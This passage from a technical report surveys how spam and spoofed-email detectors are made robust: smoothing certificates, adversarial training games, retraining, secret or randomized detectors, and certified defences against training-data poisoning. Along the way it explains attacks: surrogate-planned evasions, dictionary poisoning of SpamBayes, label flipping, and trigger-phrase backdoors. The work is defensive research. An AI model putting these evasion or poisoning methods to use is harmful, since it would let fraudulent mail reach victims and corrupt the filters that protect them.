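Other recent methods instead limit the kinds of edits they cover. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words and replaces them with similar ones, which suits defending against an attacker who swaps synonyms. A certificate that covers only replacements no longer applies if the attacker inserts a word. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine text and images. Randomly replacing a quarter of the text cut its classifier's accuracy to 32%, and replacing half cut it to 4%.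 The certificates therefore cover only words added at the end, where replacing half of them left accuracy at 89%, but an email attacker can write anywhere in the message.

### What a certificate means for an email

The deletion certificate holds even against a white-box attacker who knows the deletion rate, as long as the attacker doesn't know which words the detector will delete. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same assumption and point out that it doesn't require a permanent secret, because the detector can choose the words at random after each email arrives.

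The 95% confidence refers to the sampling, so for up to 5% of emails, an unlucky set of copies could produce a radius that is too large. A tester can reduce this risk by raising the confidence level. With 4,000 unanimous votes, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence lowers the proven share of agreeing copies only from about 99.9% to 99.8%, and the radius at p = 0.90 is still 6.

When the guaranteed majority is small, a vote on a random sample of copies can still miss a spoofed email. In the example with six added words, the proof guarantees that the classifier would flag at least 50.5% of all possible copies. If the true share were that low, a vote on 1,000 random copies would fail to flag the email more than a third of the time, and the attacker could send it again if it was caught. A provider could reduce this risk by using more copies or by holding back emails whose vote is close.

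The certificate guarantees nothing beyond six edits, so it does not cover a language model's rewrite of an invoice, which changes most of the words. It also does not cover forged headers, a different delivery route or a hijacked account, because it counts only edits to the words that the classifier reads. It applies to one email and one finished detector, unlike proofs about all possible inputs or about tampering with the training data.

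A certificate can also apply to a wrong verdict. If the detector misses a malicious email, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss every variant within the radius. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that the number of edits is only a proxy for whether a change preserves meaning. Suppose a known-sender attacker takes one of Ana's real invoices and replaces the account number, which counts as one edit. If the detector passes the real invoice with a radius of 6, the certificate proves that it will also pass the fraudulent one.

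## Training a detector against an attacker who knows it

Certificates cover only a few edits per email. A provider can also prepare for evasion during training by searching for the detector that performs best after a white-box attacker has responded to it.

### The min-max game

Researchers model this as a game with two moves. The defender picks a detector, and the attacker studies it and answers with the best evasion for each malicious email. The defender therefore has to solve this problem:

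minimize over w: Σ loss(w, x) + Σ max loss(w, x′) + λ‖w‖²

The first sum runs over the legitimate training emails and the second over the malicious ones. The symbols mean:

- w is the detector's list of weights, including the constant b.
- The loss is a penalty for a wrong or barely correct score. A common choice is the hinge loss, which for a malicious email is 1 minus the score, or zero if the score is above 1.
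- x′ ranges over A(x), the set of versions of x that the threat model allows. The max is the attacker's move.
- ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It discourages large weights, which tend to fit the training mail too closely, and λ sets how much this matters.

With the threshold at 0, every malicious email that the attacker can get through adds at least 1 to the total, so the total is never lower than the number of such emails. Reducing the total therefore limits the worst-case error on the training mail. The max is the hard part, because the best evasions change whenever the weights do.

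### Deleted features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) solved the game for an attacker who can delete up to K features from each email by setting them to zero. A 200-word email has about 2.5 billion possible five-word deletions, but sorting a linear detector's weights finds the worst one.

One of the two spam filters from the earlier example has three suspicious words that weigh 1.6, 1.1 and 0.9, and the other has twelve that weigh 0.3 each.

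| | Three heavy words | Twelve light words |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0 |
| Score after the worst two deletions | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Hinge loss after the worst two deletions | 0.6 | 0 |

Both filters have the same hinge loss on unmodified mail, but once the attacker can delete two words, the filter with smaller weights has the lower loss. The penalty on squared weights also favors that filter, but it applies to every feature in the same way, whereas the game with the attacker penalizes large weights only where deletions would bring an email close to the threshold.

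Globerson and Roweis rewrote the attacker's maximization as an equivalent minimization. This turned the game into a single quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. They also ran a toy test with twenty features, one of which was much more informative than the others. An ordinary SVM made more errors as they deleted that feature more often, while the game-trained classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant.

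The program needs a variable for every feature of every training email, so it was practical for about 1,000 emails with 1,000 features. It doesn't cover an attacker who adds harmless words. It also lets the attacker delete features from legitimate mail, which makes sense for a failing sensor but is too pessimistic for spam.

### A defender who commits first

Attackers usually want money, and they make the detector fail only to get it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that a fraudster's goal of profit is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's goal of catching spam with almost no false positives. Training against the most damaging attacker can therefore be too pessimistic.

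In their game, each side tries to minimize its own loss. The attacker's loss increases when the detector classifies an email in a way the attacker doesn't want, and also increases with the squared distance between the email's old and new features. The defender commits to a set of weights, and the attacker sees them and picks the response that minimizes its loss. The defender therefore looks for the weights that minimize its own loss after that response, and assumes the worst if the attacker has several equally good ones. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts.

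An alternative is to model both sides as choosing at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a defender can rely on this approach only if the attacker is rational, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker knows nothing about the chosen detector. The last condition fails here because a white-box attacker knows the detector.

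Having the defender commit first is the right model for a white-box attacker, but training the detector then means solving one optimization problem nested inside another. Such problems are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by letting features take any value. The attacker's best response to a linear detector is then to shift every feature in proportion to its weight. This reduces the two problems to one, for which a standard solver can find at least a locally good solution.

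Email features rarely allow this. For the spoofed invoice in the toy detector, the smallest shift that lowers the score from 1.5 to 0 looks like this:

| Feature | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope and From domains differ | +2.0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Subject mentions an invoice | +0.5 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Replies to an earlier email | −1.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Header order matches Ana's past mail | −2.0 | 0 | 0.29 |

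An email is either a reply or not, so a shift that makes it 21% of a reply produces an email that nobody can send. A detector trained against such shifts may still fail on the emails that attackers can send.

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) keeps the features at 0 or 1 and writes the game as a mixed-integer linear program, the kind of problem Kantchelian and colleagues used to attack tree ensembles. Listing every possible attack would make the program far too large, so the method starts with a few attacks and solves for the best weights. It then computes the best attacks on those weights, adds them to the program and solves it again. It also sorts the malicious emails into 100 groups and treats each group as one attacker.

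In tests that included the Enron mail, this method beat both an ordinary SVM and Brückner and Scheffer's game. But the program could handle only dozens of features, and a filter's vocabulary alone usually has thousands.

### Retraining on the evasions found

Retraining is a cheaper way to approximate the same game. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a procedure that works with any learning algorithm and any attack program:

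1. Train a detector on the original mail.
2. Run the attack program on every malicious training email, using the current detector.
3. Add each evading version that is not already in the training data, labeled as malicious. Keep the originals and all earlier additions.
4. Train again on the enlarged collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack program finds nothing new.

Retraining took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments. On Enron mail with 30 features, it did nearly as well as the exact program and took much less time. It also worked with 2,000 word features for a logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. The ordinary classifiers did badly when changes were easy for the attacker, while the retrained ones did about equally well however hard changes were.

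When the procedure stops, the training data already contains, for every malicious email, the attack program's best evasion of the final detector. The final training loss includes the loss on each of these evasions, plus the losses on the original emails and older evasions, which can only increase it. It is therefore an upper bound on the loss that this attack program can cause on the training mail. The proof fails if someone removes or reweights the added emails to restore the original balance between malicious and legitimate mail.

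The bound applies only to the attack program used in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds if real attackers find better evasions than the program does, which is likely whenever the program relies on an approximate search. Their search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time and can get stuck in a local optimum, so they restart it from many random points. They report that a few restarts were usually enough to find the best attack, but only the best under their model of the attacker.

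If the attack program only adds harmless words, retraining teaches the detector to ignore those words, and the attacker can switch to replacing suspicious words with synonyms, which the program never tried. DistilBERT showed the same pattern earlier, when training on typos helped much more against typos than training on shifted embeddings did.

Li and colleagues found that a retrained classifier still resisted an attacker even when training had assumed the wrong formula for how difficult each change was for the attacker, including when the attacker could easily swap similar words. This is encouraging for a defender who has misjudged those difficulties. But the attacker was still changing the same word features, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker altered something that training had treated as fixed, such as the headers.

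They also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter. The people did much worse than the automated attack. Retraining on a simulation of their behavior made the filter catch more of their real attempts, which suggests that a realistic attack model can be useful even if it is far from the worst case. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiment used only ten original emails.

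Each round of retraining can add another version of every malicious email but adds no legitimate mail, which could push the detector toward flagging more mail. Li and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered data, but their main comparison used handwritten digits. After retraining, a mail provider would have to reset the threshold using new legitimate mail and check how many malicious emails the detector still catches.

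### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often drop features to make a detector faster or to stop it from memorizing its training data, but this can make evasion easier. Suppose a designer keeps only four of the words in the filter with twelve low-weight words. If those words usually appear together, retraining can raise the four remaining weights to 0.9 each and lose little accuracy on ordinary mail. A spam email containing all twelve words still scores 3.1, but the attacker now has to remove only four words instead of eleven.

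For a linear detector, a simple rule gives the minimum:

number of changes ≥ amount the score must fall / largest weight

Spreading the same total weight over more features makes the largest weight smaller, so the attacker needs more changes.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014) tested this on Enron mail with four types of classifier, using 5 to 1,000 features chosen from a pool of 3,000. Classifiers usually needed more features to reach their lowest error when there was an attacker than when there was none. Their game-based training also gave weight to more features as they made the attacker stronger.

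However, evenly spread weights alone are not a reliable sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear spam classifiers and found almost no correlation between how evenly each one spread its weights and the average number of changes needed to evade it. They suggest that this is because evenness ignores the emails. For example, a spam email that scores only 0.2 above the threshold can pass after one change that lowers its score by 0.3, however evenly the filter spreads its weights.

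Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the number of changes directly while selecting features. For a set F of a chosen size, they look for:

maximize over F: accuracy(F) + μ · hardness(F)

Hardness is the average minimum number of changes needed to evade a classifier that uses only the features in F, and μ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to increase hardness. The search starts with no features and tries adding each one. For every candidate set, it trains a classifier, attacks it, and calculates the sum. It keeps the best addition and repeats until the set is large enough.

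They tested this with a linear SVM on the 2007 spam collection (25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam). They selected smaller vocabularies from 500 words, with and without the hardness term, and let an attacker change up to 20 words per email. At a false-positive rate of 1%, both kinds of vocabulary caught about the same amount of unmodified spam. Under attack, those chosen with the hardness term always caught significantly more, both against a white-box attacker and against one who knew the chosen words but had to train a surrogate model on 500 emails.

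The improvement delays evasion but does not prevent it. Even the attacker with the surrogate model could almost certainly get a spam email through by changing up to 20 words. The search is also slow, because choosing 100 words out of 500 requires training and attacking classifiers for 45,050 candidate sets. It treats every word change as equally hard. A version for spoofed email would need realistic estimates of how hard each change is, and would then probably select features of the delivery route over features of the wording.

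Another option is to merge features that an attacker can exchange for one another. Li and Vorobeychik grouped words, so that each feature recorded whether an email contained any word in a group. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. This simple method often beat Brückner and Scheffer's game on Enron mail but did relatively poorly on the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used.

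### Properties that hold for every input

Retraining and feature selection depend on the attacks tried during training. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) instead train a classifier until a solver proves that it has certain properties for every possible input. Unlike a certificate for a single email, this proof also covers new kinds of message.

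One of their classifiers detects Twitter accounts that post spam. It uses 15 features, eight of which are cheap for a spammer to change, such as the length of the profile description and the number of tweets. The team required five properties:

| Property | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | All else equal, the score never falls when an account follows more people or posts a larger share of links, and never rises when it is older or has more followers |
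| Stability | Changing one cheap feature moves the score by at most 8 |
| High confidence | An account flagged with at least 98% confidence stays flagged after any change to one cheap feature |
| Redundancy | Such an account also stays flagged after any changes within one pair of related cheap features |
| Small neighborhood | Moving every feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation moves the score by at most 5 |

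The properties differ a lot in strength. A confidence of 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so under the stability limit of 8, changing one easy-to-change feature could turn a confident "spam" into a confident "legitimate". The high-confidence property rules this out. It also addresses the weakness that Allagan and colleagues found in phishing-website classifiers, where features that are easy to change could outweigh those that are hard to change. But it covers changes to only one easy-to-change feature, and a spammer can easily change several.

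The choice of monotone features is based partly on prices. Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. If more followers can only lower the score, a spammer who wants to use this feature to evade the classifier has to pay for more followers.

### How training alternates with verification

The classifier is a list of rules. Each rule adds a number to the score if its conditions hold, much like a leaf in a decision tree. Training starts with one tree's worth of rules and then alternates between two programs:

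1. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs that breaks a property. For an email detector, it might find that a message with three deceptive links scores lower than the same message with one.
2. If it finds such a pair, the trainer adds a constraint that puts the two scores in the right order. It then adjusts the rules to fit the training data as well as possible while respecting all the constraints collected so far.
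3. The verifier checks the new rules. When it proves that no pair breaks any property, the program adds another tree to improve accuracy, and the cycle starts again.

Like Kantchelian and colleagues' attack, the verifier uses an integer linear program, but with two copies of the input and no fixed starting point. If the program has no solution, the property holds for all inputs. The procedure always ends, but it can fail if no rules satisfy all the constraints.

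Chen and colleagues trained on 36,000 accounts and tested on 4,000.

| Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Proven properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree ensemble | 87.0% | 2.3% | None |
| Tree ensemble with built-in monotonicity | 86.7% | 2.7% | Monotonicity |
| Linear, with signs of weights fixed | 70.1% | 2.4% | Monotonicity, small neighborhood |
| Rules trained for monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | Monotonicity |
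| Rules trained for all five | 81.6% | 2.4% | All five |

The classifier proven to have all five properties missed 18.4% of the spam accounts, about 40% more than the 13.0% missed by the ordinary ensemble. For a designer who needs only monotonicity, the older method of building it into the trees was more accurate.

The team also trained neural networks by attacking each property during training, without a verifier. Of the five networks trained for a single property, four still had inputs that violated that property. The attack found no such inputs for the fifth, but this does not prove that none exist.

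These results don't transfer directly to email. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, a detector would wrongly flag 240 of Ben's 10,000 legitimate emails. Training took a median of 29 hours with 15 features, compared with a minute for an ordinary ensemble, and Gascon and colleagues' detector has hundreds of thousands of features. A designer also can't tell from the properties what share of spam accounts an attacker could still disguise, and would need to measure that separately.

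### Which email features can be monotone

A good candidate for a monotone feature is the number of links whose visible text names one domain but which lead to another, because an email with more of these links should never look safer than the same email with fewer. If the score can't fall as this number rises, the attacker gains nothing by adding such links and has to remove them instead, though the fraud may depend on them.

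If a detector learns Ana's habits, its suspicion score can't safely be monotone in the number of Received lines. Suppose her emails normally arrive with four. An email with one may have skipped her organization's servers, and an email with nine may have taken a strange route, so both are suspicious. If the score could only rise with the number of lines, an email sent directly to Ben's server would look safest. If it could only fall, an attacker could make any email look less suspicious by inserting false lines.

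The detector could instead measure how far the number of lines is from Ana's usual four and require the score never to fall as that distance grows. This rule is sensible, but a known-sender attacker can count the lines in one of her emails and add false lines to the spoofed email until the totals match.

A monotonic detector can also discard useful evidence, which is why the restricted spam filter in *Non-Negative Networks* was less accurate on ordinary mail. As a compromise, the detector could lower the score only for features that are hard to forge, such as a passing DMARC result for a domain the recipient often hears from.

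### Random detectors and secret features

So far, the attacker has known exactly which detector will classify the email. A provider could instead train several detectors and pick one at random for each email. The attacker may know every detector and its probability of being picked, but not which one was picked.

In this made-up example, detectors A and B each have a false-positive rate of 0.01%. An attacker can evade either one by making three changes to a spoofed invoice, but each detector requires a different three, and evading both takes six.

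| Rule | Evasion with three changes | If the attacker learns the draw | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 100% | No draw | 0.01% |
| Pick A or B at random | 50% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Flag if either one flags | 0% | No draw | Up to 0.02% |

Picking one of the two detectors at random halves the attacker's success rate without adding false positives, as long as the choice stays secret. If the attacker learns the choice before writing the email, for instance because the random numbers are predictable, they can prepare the right three changes and the benefit disappears. Running both detectors is safer and doesn't depend on secrecy, but it can double the false positives and always doubles the computation.

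The benefit also depends on the detectors failing on different emails. If the same three changes evade both, the draw makes no difference. This is a concern for text detectors because the two that Ahmed and Pourmoafi compared made most of their errors on the same emails.

Even a secret draw gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If the provider draws again for each copy, an attacker who sends the three-change invoice three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider instead keeps the same detector for each recipient, an attacker who can see which emails arrive could work out which detector it is. Randomized smoothing has the same problem when its vote is close.

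Keeping features secret has a similar weakness. Suppose the provider uses only four of the twelve suspicious words, at 0.9 each, and hides which four. An attacker who doesn't know them has to remove all twelve to be sure of evading the filter, compared with eleven for the open filter that uses every word. If the list leaks, removing those four is enough.

Hiding an additional check, like the secret alarm that Miller and colleagues favor, avoids this trade-off. If the main detector keeps all its features and the provider flags an email whenever either one classifies it as spoofed, an attacker who learns the secret must still evade both the main detector and the check. The extra check adds false positives whether or not it stays secret.

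## When the attacker knows or alters the training data

A detector's weights come from its training mail. An attacker who can read that mail can work out much of what the provider wants to keep secret, which helps the attacker evade the detector but doesn't change it. An attacker who can alter the mail can poison the detector, changing its weights and possibly weakening it for everyone who relies on it.

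### Planning an attack on a copy

An attacker who has the training emails can train a surrogate model, privately search for emails that evade it, and send those to the real detector. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* says it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the exact training data, but that a real attacker could use a similar collection instead. For a system that scans email for malware, *FRAME* (2025), a method for scoring the risks of attacks on machine learning, rates a surrogate built from public data as a slightly greater risk (6.87) than one built from the real training data (6.48). The real data gives a closer copy, but public data is much easier to get. Public data is less useful against a detector that learns each sender's habits, because it contains none of Ana's emails.

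Whether an evasion carries over depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose both are linear, and the attacker shifts the features in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. The real score then changes like this:

drop in the real score = d · ‖w‖ · cos θ

Here d is the size of the shift, ‖w‖ is the length of the real detector's list of weights, and θ is the angle between that list and the surrogate's. The cosine of θ is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. An attacker who has the real weights gets a cosine of 1. An attacker whose surrogate gives a cosine of 0.5 needs a shift twice as large to cause the same drop.

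*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that the target's sensitivity and its agreement with the surrogate also matter for more complicated classifiers. It also finds that a smooth surrogate works better than an irregular one. On an irregular surrogate, the search can get stuck in a small dip in the score, and an evasion found there may not work on the target.

A simple surrogate can therefore be enough for planning evasions. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested this on language models that classify network traffic. Evasions planned on a logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those planned on a tree ensemble 50.1%.

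The evidence from email is more uneven. Hotoğlu and colleagues designed an attack using their LSTM spam filter, and it hurt DistilBERT far more than the convolutional network. They also cite an attack by Gu and colleagues that added words chosen to fool a naive Bayes filter. The same emails fooled a logistic regression, a decision tree and a linear SVM.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message spam, reports that transfer between text classifiers can also be asymmetric. Evasions planned on one model may fool a second model even if evasions planned on the second don't fool the first. A provider that tests its detector with a single surrogate could therefore get a reassuring result only because evasions planned on that surrogate transfer poorly to the detector.

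An attacker who has only a surrogate also can't tell when to stop changing an email, because the surrogate may pass an email that the real detector still flags. The attacker can make more changes than the surrogate requires, but this may make the email less convincing. In Zhang and colleagues' spam test, an attacker with only a surrogate almost always evaded the detector after making enough changes.

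### How an outsider's email gets into training

Spam changes, so providers have to retrain their filters on recent mail, some of which comes from attackers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described several ways an attacker's emails can get into the training data. If an organization retrains on everything it receives, it will include the attacker's emails. If people label the mail by hand, those emails will still be included, correctly labeled as spam. Even if the organization retrains only on the filter's mistakes, an attacker may be able to write emails that the filter gets wrong.

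User reports also give outsiders some control over the labels. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that getting malicious data into a system can be as easy as creating a user account. Someone with many accounts at Ben's provider could report spoofed emails as legitimate. The damage would depend on how much weight the provider gives to reports from new accounts.

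When training data is labeled automatically, an attacker can instead exploit the labeler's mistakes. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studied malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus programs. The attacker finds files that the antivirus program labels wrongly and gets them into the training data, so that the detector later misjudges a particular file. This worked when Microsoft Defender supplied the labels. A mail provider that labels its training mail with an older filter has a similar problem, since any email that reliably fools the older filter also trains the new one on a wrong label.

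### Poisoning SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested their attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes, which gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

word score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

It adjusts this for rare words and combines the scores of the most telling words in each email. It then labels the email legitimate, unsure or spam.

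In the simplest attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The user correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. Suppose the training data has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and Ana's surname occurs in ten legitimate emails and no spam. The surname's spam score is 0. After the attacker adds 100 dictionary emails that include the surname, its score rises to 0.91. The score of a more common word, which occurs in 100 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, rises from 0.17 to 0.54.

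Adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With that many errors, most users would probably turn the filter off, and all the spam would get through.

The attacker controlled only 1% of the emails but far more of the text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training data. Excluding very long emails from training would stop this version of the attack, although the attacker could switch to shorter lists of well-chosen words.

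In a second attack, the attacker tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained words the email was likely to use. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the 20 target emails. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but they also say the training mail contained 5,000 emails, which would make the figure 6%.

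Both attacks raise the false-positive rate, but someone who sends spoofed email usually wants to lower the true-positive rate. Nelson and colleagues expected that poisoned emails labeled as legitimate could lower it, but they restricted their attacker to emails labeled as spam. Blocking legitimate email could still help an impersonator, for instance if Ana's warning about a fake invoice ends up in Ben's spam folder.

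They also tried two defenses. The first trains a small filter with and without each new email, and rejects the email if it makes the filter noticeably worse on other mail. This caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It couldn't detect the emails aimed at a single target, because those make the filter misclassify a future email that the provider doesn't have yet. The second defense resets the thresholds after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training emails were attacks.

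### Flipping labels in a spoofing detector

Imam tested poisoning on a spoofed-email detector. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could flip labels in its training data, which takes more access than sending emails. One version of the attack flipped labels at random, and the other chose which labels to flip using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

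The random forest and the language model BERT were hardly better than guessing on spoofed email even before the attack, so the results don't measure their robustness. Flipping 200 labels, a quarter of the training set, lowered the random forest's accuracy by about five points, but with only a few hundred test emails, chance alone could change it by about six.

Imam therefore repeated the experiment on a collection of Twitter spam. The tables call the results attack success rates, but the figures are accuracies.

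| Labels flipped | BERT | Random forest | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 at random | 81% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 283 at random | 84% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 100 chosen with SHAP | 82% | 95.8% | 92% |
| 283 chosen with SHAP | 72% | 89.8% | 85% |

Imam reports that the 283 flips were 12.5% of the labels. For the random forest, the choice of labels mattered much more than their number. It lost half a point after 283 random flips and ten points after 283 chosen ones. BERT's results are harder to interpret because it lost 15 points after 100 random flips but only 12 after 283. Differences between training runs may therefore account for several points in that column.

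The attacker's stated goal was to get malicious messages through, but accuracy doesn't show whether the new errors were missed spam or false alarms. The random forest's perfect score on clean data also suggests that this collection was unusually easy to classify. Unlike emails, tweets have no delivery route or authentication results.

Imam suggests watching for changes in which features matter most to the detector. After the attack on the spoofed-email data, links fell from second to fourth place in the random forest's ranking. But a classifier barely better than guessing has no stable ranking, so ordinary retraining might also have changed the order.

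### Removing suspicious training mail

Many defenses against poisoning look for odd emails in the training data and delete them before training. Koh and colleagues tested five such rules. They delete emails that:

- are far from the average email with the same label;
- are far from that average along the line that connects the two labels' averages;
- fit badly with a detector trained on all the data;
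- don't follow the main patterns in the data;
- are far from their nearest neighbors.

Earlier poisoning attacks failed against these rules because those attacks weren't designed with such defenses in mind. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that took the defenses into account, and raised a linear SVM's error rate on Enron mail from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. For comparison, a filter that never flagged anything would be wrong on about 30% of the emails in one version of this collection, because about that share was spam.

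The attacks put many poisoned emails in almost the same place, so none looks isolated. Two distinct emails, copied many times, are enough to attack an SVM as effectively as a more varied set. One attack picks a bad set of weights, then searches within the limits set by the cleaning rules for emails that would lead the training program to those weights. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The poisoned emails had to have whole-number word counts, but they might still have looked strange to a person.

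The usual penalty on large weights is not a reliable defense either. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* suggests it may help against some kinds of poisoning, but Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a detector easier to poison, because the detector is then less able to fit a few poisoned emails as exceptions.

If the attacker changes only the labels, the training data may contain no odd emails to find. Dey and Islam (2026) studied this kind of attack on images in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. Flipping 3% of the labels planted a backdoor. The classifier worked almost normally, but it misclassified 99.7% of the targeted images when they carried a certain pattern. The email equivalent would be a detector that passes any spoofed email containing a certain phrase.

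A defender can look for flipped labels by comparing each image's label with the labels of the most similar images. When Dey and Islam measured similarity with the poisoned classifier, the area under the curve was 0.546, barely better than guessing. With a public image model that was not trained on the labels, it was 0.967. A mail provider could check its labels in the same way, using a language model that was not trained on them.

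Finding more of the flipped labels didn't always make the retrained classifier safer. In two of four tests, a rival method ranked the flipped labels better than Dey and Islam's preferred method but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. Even their preferred method left about a quarter of the attack in three of the tests. They recommend judging a defense by retraining the classifier and attacking it again.

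### What a certificate against poisoning bounds

A poisoning certificate puts an upper bound on the damage that any poisoned training data could do, whereas the certificates for small edits cover one email and a detector that is already trained. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the detector's average loss on future mail. The attacker knows the clean training data and the learning algorithm, and can add εn emails to a clean set of n. The defender deletes outliers and then trains a linear SVM on the rest.

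The proof compares the trained detector with any fixed list of weights w that the defender cares to choose:

average loss ≤ (average loss of w on clean mail) + ε · (largest loss of w on any email the outlier rule allows)

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned mail together, so that total can't be higher than it would be with any other weights w. With w, each poisoned email adds at most the largest loss that the outlier rule allows. Because losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean mail can't exceed its total loss. It is therefore at most the loss of w on the clean mail plus the most that the poisoned emails could add. The defender then looks for the w that gives the lowest bound.

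For example, suppose w has an average loss of 0.05 on clean mail, ε is 3%, and no allowed email has a loss above 4. The bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17. Every misclassified email has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 17% of the verdicts can be wrong, whatever the attacker adds.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Future mail resembles the clean training mail, and there is enough of it that the loss on one is close to the loss on the other.
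- Deleting outliers doesn't remove clean emails that matter to the detector.
- The attacker can't influence the outlier rule.
- Training finds the lowest possible loss. This holds for a linear SVM but not for a neural network, which can get stuck at a worse solution.

The bound was useful on two sets of images. Even with 30% poisoned data, the certified error was at most 7% for handwritten digits and 10% for photographs of dogs and fish, and no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4%. For Enron spam, with 4,137 training emails and 5,166 words, the bound was far above the error from the best attack they found, partly because it allows emails with fractional word counts, which nobody can send. Text also has many irrelevant words, which make it easier for the attacker to get past the outlier rule.

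The assumption about the outlier rule is the hardest to meet. In these tests, the rule used the true average of each class, which a real defender doesn't know. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the averages from the poisoned data instead, an attacker with 30% poisoned data could shift them and raise the error on digits from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% limit proved for the ideal rule. With up to 5% poisoned data, the researchers could still certify that the damage was small.

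The method is meant for comparing defenses at the design stage, because calculating the bound requires clean data. The bound also covers only average loss, so an attacker who wants one fake invoice to reach a particular recipient can succeed without making the detector noticeably worse on other mail.

### How many labels protect one verdict

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels an attacker must flip to change the verdict on one chosen input. They define this as the fewest flips that allow some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the attacker's preferred verdict on that input. Finding this number is NP-complete, so they calculate lower and upper bounds.

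The lower bound comes from splitting the training data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the chosen input with the label the attacker wants, training a classifier, and counting how many of the original labels it gets wrong. None of the 15 datasets contains email. The closest is probably a set of 18,000 tweets, where the average lower bound was 8 label flips and the average upper bound 4,256.

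An attacker who knows the model can need far fewer label flips than the upper bound. For 99% of the same tweets, an earlier white-box method found sets of flips that averaged 216, although retraining on the flipped labels gave the desired verdict only about half the time. The lower bound isn't guaranteed either, because it assumes that the classifier fits every training label. Real classifiers get some of them wrong, so fewer flips may be enough to change a borderline verdict.

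Newer certificates cover the training procedure itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a range that must contain the weights after each training step, whatever the attacker did to a limited number of training examples. If every set of weights in the final range gives the same verdict on an email, the attacker can't have changed that verdict. The ranges can become too wide to prove anything, because any overestimate in one step carries over to the next.

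*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes the training procedure as a mixed-integer program. Its certificates are sound and complete, meaning the method can certify all the verdicts that the attacker can't change, and no others. An exact solution is likely to be practical only for small detectors and training sets, because the program has to represent every training step. A provider that retrains its detector every week would also need new certificates each time.

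## Why no detector can guarantee to catch a perfect copy

If a spoofed email has exactly the same features as one that Ana might really send, a detector has to treat the two alike, so it either misses the fake or flags the real one. This overlap between spoofed and real mail limits every detector, even with clean training data and a complete search for evasions.

### A limit on every detector

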